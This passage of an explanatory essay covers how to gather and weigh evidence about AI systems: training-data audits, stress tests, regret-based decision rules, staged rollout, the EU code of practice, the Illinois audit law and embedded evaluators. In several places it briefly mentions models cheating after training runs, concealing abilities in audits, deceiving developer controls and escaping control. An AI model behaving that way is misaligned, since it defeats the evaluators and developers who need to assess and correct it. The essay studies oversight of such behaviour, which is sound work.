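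A developer can also test the effect directly by training one set of copies with the data and another without. If copies with the data lie in 6 percent of cases and copies without it in 2 percent, the data account for 4 percentage points. The comparison needs several copies of each kind, because the random seed alone can make copies differ. Training a large commercial model repeatedly would be very expensive. Trials on small models can still give useful warnings, since many of the datasets that Ye and colleagues found with a small model had the same effect on larger models and other model families. Finding no effect in a small model is weaker evidence about a large one.

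Records of earlier versions and training runs can narrow the search for a cause. According to The Decoder, METR called for investigations after the Hugging Face incident to establish whether misconduct can be traced to particular reinforcement learning runs and whether it appeared suddenly. Investigators should also check whether the developer's planned fix would address the cause. If saved versions of the model begin to cheat only after one run, that run may well be the cause, and repeating it with a changed reward would test this. METR expects a full investigation could take weeks or months.

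When the records are missing or secret, auditors can try to infer the training data from the model. A model usually predicts text it was trained on more accurately than similar text it was not, and *A Statistical Framework for Training Data Auditing of Large Language Models* (2026) uses such differences to test whether single documents or whole collections were in the training data. Auditors can also check for a benchmark's questions this way, and if the model was trained on them, a high score is weak evidence of its ability. The inference is uncertain because a model may also accurately predict text that is full of common phrases or resembles something else in the training data. The model's activations provide another signal but do not remove the uncertainty. *idSCD* (2026) uses them to identify training datasets, but warns against treating its results as definitive proof that a developer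 used a dataset.

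## Choosing evidence and deciding with what remains unknown

Evaluators have limited time and companies give them limited access, so they have to choose which evidence to collect. If two systems have produced the same results so far, new evidence can tell them apart only if it is more likely with one system than with the other.

Suppose that 1 in 10 screening systems is fragile, meaning that its accuracy will collapse when a hospital replaces its scanner, and that the rest are sound. Bayes' rule gives the effect of a new result:

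odds that the system is fragile = earlier odds × (chance of the result if fragile / chance of the result if sound)

Fragile and sound systems do equally well on ordinary images, so the fraction in brackets, called the likelihood ratio, is 1. The odds that the system is fragile therefore stay at 1 to 9, a probability of 10 percent, however many ordinary results the hospital collects. The hospital then adds a stress test that 80 percent of fragile systems and 5 percent of sound ones fail.

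| Out of 1,000 systems | Fail the stress test | Pass the stress test |
|---|---|---|
| Fragile (100) | 80 | 20 |
| Sound (900) | 45 | 855 |
| Share that is fragile | 80/125 = 64% | 20/875 = 2.3% |

A failure raises the probability that the system is unsound from 10 to 64 percent, and a pass lowers it to 2.3 percent. Even after a failure, the system has a 36 percent chance of being sound, because sound systems are much more common than unsound ones.

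Passing another stress test with the same error rates would lower the probability to about 0.5 percent, provided that the two tests err independently.

### What a test is worth

A result that separates the systems still has no practical value if the hospital would make the same choice whatever it was. Let a sound system bring a benefit of 10 and a fragile one a loss, both compared with buying nothing. The hospital gains on average by buying if

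probability that the system is sound > loss / (loss + 10)

| Loss from a fragile system | Probability needed | Untested (90% sound) | After a pass (97.7% sound) | After a failure (36% sound) | Value of the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 33% | Buy | Buy | Buy | 0 |
| 40 | 80% | Buy | Buy | Don't buy | 2.75 |
| 1,000 | 99% | Don't buy | Don't buy | Don't buy | 0 |

If the loss is 40, buying the system untested gains the hospital an average of 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 40 = 5. Buying it only if it passes the test gains an average of 0.855 × 10 − 0.02 × 40 = 7.75, so the test is worth 2.75. The test would not change the decision if the loss were 5, because the hospital would buy even a system that failed, or if the loss were 1,000, because it would not buy even one that passed.

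A stricter test might fail 99 percent of fragile systems and 40 percent of sound ones. A pass would then raise the probability that a system is sound to 99.8 percent. This test is worth 4.4 to a hospital that would lose 1,000 from a fragile system, but only 0.36 to a hospital that would lose 40, because a hospital using it would reject so many sound systems.

In the early 1950s, the statistician David Blackwell worked out when one source of evidence is at least as good as another for everybody. It is if and only if someone could produce the second from the first by discarding detail or adding noise, without knowing the truth. A complete X-ray log is better than a headline accuracy of 94 percent because anyone can calculate the accuracy from the log but can't use it to rebuild the log. Nobody could produce either stress test's results from the other's in this way, so the choice between the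 tests depends on how serious a mistake would be.

The economist Bengt Holmström applied a related idea to pay in 1979. In his model, an employer sees a result but not how hard the employee worked. The employer should also base pay on another signal exactly when that signal adds information about effort beyond what the result provides. For example, a landowner who can't watch a tenant farmer should consider both the harvest and the rainfall. The farmer can't control the rain, but a poor harvest is stronger evidence of idleness in a year with good rain than in a drought.

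For the same reason, a hospital that judges a vendor by accuracy should record how difficult the cases were, even though difficulty is not a property of the AI. The vendor may also respond to the contract, as Holmström's employee does. If its payment depends on headline accuracy, it has a reason to steer its product away from hard cases.

### Matching evidence to the question

The table lists evidence that can separate systems with the same ordinary results.

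| Question | Evidence that separates the systems | Key assumption | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| How much does the AI contribute? | Randomised rollout | AI at one site does not affect results at another | Effects on individual cases, and effects elsewhere or after longer use |
| Will it hold up when conditions change? | Stress tests in which competing features have different values | The tests cover the changes that will occur | Changes nobody thought of |
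| How often will it fail badly? | Tests in the dangerous condition, and near-miss reports | Someone suspects the condition and knows how common it is in use | Dangers nobody suspects |
| How much does safety depend on safeguards? | Logs of blocked actions, and tests with a safeguard off | The logs contain every attempt, or the model acts the same with the safeguard off | One cause that disables several safeguards |
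| Does it behave differently in tests? | Matched test and real cases, and experiments that change what the model knows about the test | The matched cases differ only in being tests | Behaviour in kinds of cases that nobody matched |
| What goals does it pursue? | Situations in which the possible goals lead to different actions | The agent does not treat the situation as a test | Goals that agree in every situation tried |

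Evidence that answers one question can be useless for another. If every hospital in a randomised rollout has the old scanner, a fragile system and a sound one will improve diagnoses equally. The rollout's results would then be equally likely with either system, a likelihood ratio of 1, so they can't show whether the system is fragile. A stress test can reveal fragility, but it can't show whether the radiologists needed either system.

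A buyer can save effort by starting with a question that might end the inquiry. If a trial shows that a system adds nothing, a hospital doesn't need to find out how well it would work with a new scanner. Some evidence can also help check an assumption that other evidence relies on. For example, a stress test of an agent relies on the agent behaving the same way outside the test, and comparing matched test and real cases can reveal whether it does.

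### Six properties and a threshold

Srivastava and Sah give six properties that an organisation's evidence should have:

- Observability: the organisation can observe the outcomes that matter for the decision.
- Attributability: it can separate the AI's contribution from other causes.
- Intervenability: it can switch off, adjust or roll back the system, both to test causal claims and to respond to failures.
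- Verifiability: an independent party can inspect the evidence and repeat the analysis.
- Calibration: claims that the organisation makes with 90 percent confidence turn out to be right about 90 percent of the time.
- Temporal validity: the evidence still applies to the current system and current conditions.

The list helps find gaps in evidence. For instance, a hospital's results lack attributability if it has no comparison group, and a vendor's unsupported claim lacks verifiability. But a hospital could have accuracy figures with all six properties and still know nothing about the next scanner, because the list doesn't include a way to test whether evidence distinguishes between the systems in question. The likelihood ratio provides that test.

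Verifiability matters because people can choose which results to report. Suppose a vendor runs ten independent stress tests and reports only one pass. A fragile system would pass at least one of the ten 89 percent of the time, and a sound one almost always would. The reported pass lowers the probability of fragility only from 10 to 9 percent. If the vendor had run only one test, a pass would lower it to 2.3 percent. An auditor who could see all ten results would notice the selective reporting. Srivastava and Sah acknowledge that their framework does not deal with manipulated evidence, and call this a serious gap for agents whose operators may have reasons to distort the evidence.

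They consider calibration the property that most distinguishes their framework from existing ones. In their example, two organisations each report 95 percent confidence that a system is safe, but such claims are right 95 percent of the time for one and only 65 percent for the other. That difference is serious, but calibration alone is not enough. If 90 percent of systems are sound, an assessor who reports 90 percent confidence in every system is perfectly calibrated but cannot tell any two of them apart. Checking calibration also requires many past claims that later proved true or false, and few organisations have such a record for rare disasters.

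For temporal validity, Srivastava and Sah suggest a formula in which confidence decays over time:

Conf ≈ Conf₀ × e^(−λ(t − t₀))

Conf₀ is the confidence at the time of the last assessment, t₀, and λ is the rate at which the evidence goes out of date. With a starting confidence of 95 percent, a required level of 90 percent and a λ of 0.01 per month, the organisation would need to reassess after 5.4 months. The formula is only an illustration, and it conflicts with another part of the paper, where confidence should fall back to its level without evidence. In the stress test example, confidence that a system is sound should fall from 97.7 percent back towards 90, but under the formula it falls towards zero. Srivastava and Sah note that evidence can also expire suddenly. For example, a hospital that replaces its scanner can no longer rely on an accuracy figure measured with the old one.

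Their decision rule is to act when confidence exceeds a threshold set in advance. The purchasing example shows how to find a threshold from the costs of both kinds of mistake. Setting it in advance stops an organisation from lowering the threshold for a system it already wants.

Srivastava and Sah leave open how to calculate confidence in a system and how to combine different kinds of evidence. If an organisation has 95 percent confidence in a system's reliability and 60 percent in its fairness, its overall confidence is 57 percent if it multiplies the two, 60 percent if it takes the lower and 77.5 percent if it averages them. With a threshold of 70 percent, only the average would allow deployment. They call how to combine evidence the most important open theoretical question in their programme.

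Organisations often merge the decision about whether a system may run (operational certification) with the decision about whether it is worth the money (investment certification). A system can pass the safety review and still deserve no further funding. Separating the two decisions also shows which evidence to ask for, since safety reviews mostly need stress tests and value reviews mostly need causal comparisons.

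A confidence threshold for action also favours the status quo. Suppose an organisation requires 90 percent confidence either to approve a system or to withdraw it, and the evidence supports neither. A new system then stays out of use, while an existing one with the same evidence stays in use. Srivastava and Sah allow an organisation in this position to defer the decision or add controls, but deferring also has consequences.

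Srivastava and Sah propose to test the framework by comparing organisations that adopt it with those that don't. But careful organisations may be more likely to adopt it, and they would probably have had fewer failures anyway.

### Deciding when the evidence leaves a range

A threshold rule needs a single number, but the data narrow a partially identified property only to a range. Analysts can add an assumption to reduce the range to a single number. When that assumption has little support, the economist Charles Manski calls the result "incredible certitude". His *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026) describes several forms of it, including "dueling certitudes", in which analysts make contradictory exact predictions from different assumptions. In the log with 20 unchecked X-rays from "What it means to identify a property from outcomes", one analyst could report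 75 percent accuracy and another 95 percent, and further analysis of the log would not show who was right.

Manski also rejects choosing the simplest explanation that fits. He knows of no serious basis for believing that simpler hypotheses are more likely to be true, and he adds that choosing them may not lead to good decisions either. His argument is a good reason not to assume that a model relies on the obvious feature. We can still use experiments that show which solutions training tends to produce, because they provide evidence about the systems and don't depend on a general preference for simplicity.

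Manski proposes combining the range with an explicit rule for deciding under uncertainty. Suppose a screening system might add 60 correct diagnoses per 1,000 patients or lose 40, and the hospital group has no evidence about which. The regret of a choice is how much less it achieves than the best choice would have achieved in the same circumstances.

| Share of patients screened with the AI | Result if it helps | Result if it harms | Regret if it helps | Regret if it harms | Largest regret |
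|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 60 | 0 | 60 |
| 60% | +36 | −24 | 24 | 24 | 24 |
| All | +60 | −40 | 0 | 40 | 40 |

The worst-case rule, also called maximin, chooses the option whose worst result is best. Here that means using no AI at all, because every other option could do harm. Minimax regret chooses the option whose largest regret is smallest. If the group must use the AI for everyone or no one, this rule favours everyone. If it can divide its patients, the best share is

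largest gain / (largest gain + largest loss) = 60 / (60 + 40) = 60 percent

A group that can justify an estimate of the probability that the AI helps does not need either rule. If that probability is above 40 percent, the group would gain on average by using the AI.

The worst-case rule is hard to defend as a general policy. *Decision Theory for Treatment Choice Problems with Partial Identification* (2023) proves that, in its model of a choice between a new policy and the status quo, this rule keeps the status quo regardless of the data. Admissibility, a weaker standard, does not help, because under partial identification every decision rule meets it, however absurd. A rule is admissible if no other rule does at least as well in every possible situation and better in some.

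Minimax regret balances the two kinds of mistake and can respond to data, but it doesn't always give a single obvious answer. The same paper finds that a rule which leaves less to chance can beat an established minimax regret rule on a more refined measure of regret. The answer also depends on how an organisation weighs large regrets. *Treatment Choice, Mean Square Regret and Partial Identification* (2023) squares the regret before averaging, so one large loss counts for more than several small ones. The best rule then always treats only a fraction of the population, however narrow the range. That fraction rises along an S-shaped curve with the t-statistic (the estimated effect divided by its standard error). On the simplest such curve, a t-statistic of 2 would mean using the AI for 88 percent of patients.

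*Econometrics For Decision Making* (2019) gives a formula for the largest possible regret when a log records only right or wrong outcomes and no further assumptions are made. If z is the minimax regret share, meaning the share of cases to give the AI that keeps the largest regret as small as possible, that regret is z(1 − z). In the log of 2,000 cases from "How much of an observed result the AI caused", the AI's average effect was between −44 and +56 points. So z is 56 percent, and the largest regret is 0.56 × 0.44, or about 25 points. The better all-or-nothing choice, using the AI in every case, has a largest regret of 44 points.

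*Econometrics For Decision Making* points out that dividing patients this way can conflict with a duty to treat equal cases equally. It also reduces regret only if harm grows with use. A bad screening system used on 60 percent of patients does 60 percent of the damage it would do if used on all of them. But an agent that could steal a company's data from any one office might do all its damage even if it were used in only one. If the loss in the table were 40 at any scale of use, using the AI for 60 percent of patients would have the same largest regret as using it for all of them.

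### Staged deployment

A partial rollout limits regret, and it can also show which possibility is true. Suppose the hospital group sees 100,000 patients a year and plans for five years. It could use the AI for a random 10,000 patients in the first year, then extend or withdraw it depending on the results. That sample is easily large enough to distinguish a gain of 6 percentage points from a loss of 4.

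| Plan | Extra correct diagnoses in five years if the AI helps | If the AI harms | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never use it | 0 | 0 | 30,000 |
| Use it for everyone at once | +30,000 | −20,000 | 20,000 |
| Use it for 10,000 patients first, then decide | +24,600 | −400 | 5,400 |

A first stage of 60,000 patients would reduce the largest regret further, to 2,400, but it would raise the possible harm from 400 lost diagnoses to 2,400. A group more worried about harming patients than about delaying a benefit would prefer the smaller stage.

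The figures assume that the first stage exposes the difference. If all its patients are scanned on the old scanner, a fragile system will pass and the group will extend it everywhere. The group should therefore include a site with a new scanner, even if this makes the first stage less typical of its current work.

For rare failures, the speed of expansion matters as much as the size of the first stage. If a stage passes without a failure and the next is ten times as large, the next could still have about 30 failures under the 3/n rule, however large the first stage was. If each stage were only twice as large as the last, the figure would be about six. The rule also assumes that later users resemble earlier ones, which is doubtful when a company starts with vetted customers. Their clean record shows little about people who want to misuse the system.

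Staging a release also requires being able to reverse it. A company can withdraw a model that it runs on its own servers, but it cannot recall parameters that others have downloaded.

### The European code of practice

Several recent rules require evidence beyond a record of results. The EU's voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) gives developers a way to show that they comply with the AI Act. According to the European Commission, the code's safety chapter is relevant only to the few companies with the most advanced models.

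Before selling such a model in the EU, a signatory must assess risks such as large cyberattacks and loss of human control. It must explain in a report why it considers the risks acceptable and what foreseeable conditions would make that reasoning fail. The report must include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test, which makes it harder for a developer to show only favourable examples. The code also calls for a safety margin to allow for mistakes, such as tests that failed to reveal a model's full abilities.

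The code requires developers to give internal and external testers adequate access, including, where appropriate, access to activations, chains of thought and a version of the model with the fewest safeguards. It suggests that at least 20 business days of testing are enough for most risks and methods. After release, developers must continue to monitor the model and give outside evaluators free access. They generally may not delay publication of the evaluators' findings for more than 30 business days. The code also lists staged access as a possible safeguard, with developers expanding access based on monitoring.

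A signatory can skip the independent evaluation and the free access after release if the model is "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier reference model. For each kind of risk, the model must meet three conditions:

- The developer foresees no materially different way in which the harm could happen.
- The model scores no higher than the reference model on relevant lightweight benchmarks, apart from negligible or minor differences.
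- The developer knows of no difference between the models that could foreseeably raise the risk materially, and has no other reasonable grounds to think the risk is higher.

This exemption makes sense for risks that depend on ability. If the earlier model could not help someone build a biological weapon, a less capable one probably can't either, and repeating the full evaluation would waste effort. The exemption makes less sense for risks that depend on how a model tends to behave. The BERT copies in "Equal test scores, different results when conditions change" differed only in their random seed, as far as their developers knew. They scored nearly the same on the standard test but very differently on a stress test. Models that conceal their abilities, as some did in AISI's audit, would also meet the benchmark condition more easily because they score below their real level.

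The code reduces these problems by requiring a wide safety margin and by considering known differences in behaviour as well as ability. But a developer can meet a condition about known differences more easily if it has looked less closely. The reference model may also never have gone through the full assessment. Any model released before the code appeared can serve as the reference if the developer understands it well enough and has no reasonable grounds to consider its risks unacceptable. An auditor could make the exemption safer by running a few stress tests on both models and granting it only if the results match.

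### The audit duty in Illinois

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315, 2026) applies its main duties to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. They must publish a framework describing how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, and from 2028 they must pay an independent auditor each year to check their compliance. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), a law firm's summary, notes that the comparable laws in California and New York do not require such an audit.

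The auditor and the developer must not have a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's payment must not depend on the findings. The auditor must have access to all materials reasonably necessary for the work, including unredacted versions of what the developer publishes. The developer can forbid copying or note-taking and require the auditor to read documents on its premises. The developer must then publish the audit report, with redactions, within 30 days.

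The audit covers whether the company followed the act and whether its internal controls work. It does not assess whether the model is safe, so a company with a weak framework could receive a clean report for following it faithfully. The audit still makes other evidence more trustworthy. For example, if an auditor finds that a company ran ten tests and described only one, that could change what the public should conclude from the passing result the company published.

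The act also requires reports of some events in which nobody was hurt. A developer must report within 72 hours if its model uses deception to get around the developer's controls, provided this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. But loss of control counts as a reportable incident only if it causes death or injury. An agent that escaped without harming or deceiving anyone could therefore stay out of the official record, even though such a near miss might be very informative.

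### The embedded-evaluator pledges

In September 2026, Anthropic and then OpenAI pledged to give independent evaluators employee-like access. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face attack, because it arose much earlier in development. Some severe risks arise while a company uses a model internally, and many depend on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every use. Apollo is preparing to do such work, so it has an interest in this conclusion, but the argument is sound. Two companies could release identical models and still differ in whether anyone would notice an agent misbehaving in training.

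Anthropic began to carry out its pledge in October. Its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced employee-like access for a team from METR, which will publish its risk assessments. The researchers have company laptops and office space, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, which relays a TechCrunch report. Anthropic gave up the right to block their publications. It can ask them to remove only a few kinds of information, such as customer data and details of model design, and METR can say publicly whether a removal was justified. Other evaluators have less freedom. SecureBio, a biosafety organisation, does narrower reviews and needs Anthropic's permission to publish.

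OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors in November. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the pilot falls short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised. Mowshowitz hopes that OpenAI will build on the pilot to provide that access.

These arrangements can cover more than the Illinois audit because METR can examine risks as well as compliance. But no law requires either company to continue them. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that companies still have considerable control over what outsiders see and which risks they investigate. Anthropic will pay Accenture, a consulting firm with which it already runs a joint business group, to act as another embedded evaluator. A group of evaluators had argued in an open letter that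 embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess, and the Illinois act would bar an auditor with a financial interest in the developer.

Companies can also grant access to one evaluator and refuse another. In the same month as the pledges, Anthropic declined to submit its latest model to a leading British AI safety institute, according to Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026). Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* had earlier proposed that every frontier developer engage at least one qualified independent evaluator to publish a review. Under such a rule, a developer could still choose a lenient evaluator.

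### The case for judging by results

A regulator could instead set a limit on harm, which is neutral between technologies, and leave the method to the developer. If a taxi company can show that its cars injure fewer people than human drivers do, the regulator does not need to know how the software works. Requiring a particular kind of internal inspection might favour models that are easy to inspect over models that are safer, and the requirement could soon be out of date. In AuditBench, some tools for internal inspection made audits less successful. The preamble to the European code leaves room for better methods by encouraging developers to find more efficient ones with equal or better safety outcomes.

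Results are also less intrusive to collect, because a company can report accidents without showing outsiders its training methods or its customers' conversations. And if the company must pay for the harm it causes, it has a reason to use what it knows about its own system, which may be far more than an inspector could learn.

Giving evaluators access has drawbacks. Each additional person who can reach a model's parameters increases the risk of theft, which developers should take into account under the European code. Anthropic considers some of its safety information too useful to malicious actors, or too commercially sensitive, to publish. Evaluators also need time from the staff who understand the system, which delays other work and is harder for small companies. Evaluators may become less critical of people they work beside every day, or of a company whose permission they need to stay.

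Even with access, reviewers may be too few to examine most of the evidence. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs argues that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab", since large banks have whole teams of resident examiners. His company sells security services, and he offers no measurements, but a simple calculation supports his point. If a company produces 100,000 relevant transcripts a week and six people each read 200, they will see about 1 percent. They can still learn a lot about a common problem from a random sample, but to find one that occurs in 1 of 100,000 transcripts, they will need to know where to look or rely on automated searches that they have tested themselves.

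Judging an AI system by its results works best when failures are frequent enough to count, each does limited damage and the system's use changes little. A tool that sorts customer emails meets all three conditions, and an audit of its activations would probably cost more than it saved. For catastrophic risks, the first informative result may be the disaster itself. Having to pay for damage afterwards also deters a company less when the damage could exceed everything it owns. The Illinois act defines a catastrophe as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident.

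A regulator can ask for evidence that distinguishes safe systems from unsafe ones, without prescribing the technology used to get it. It could require a developer to name the most plausible way its system might be unsafe despite good results, and to propose a test that a system unsafe in that way would probably fail. The developer could choose a stress test, a trial or an internal probe. An independent reviewer would need to see the test's error rates and every attempt, but not necessarily the model's parameters.
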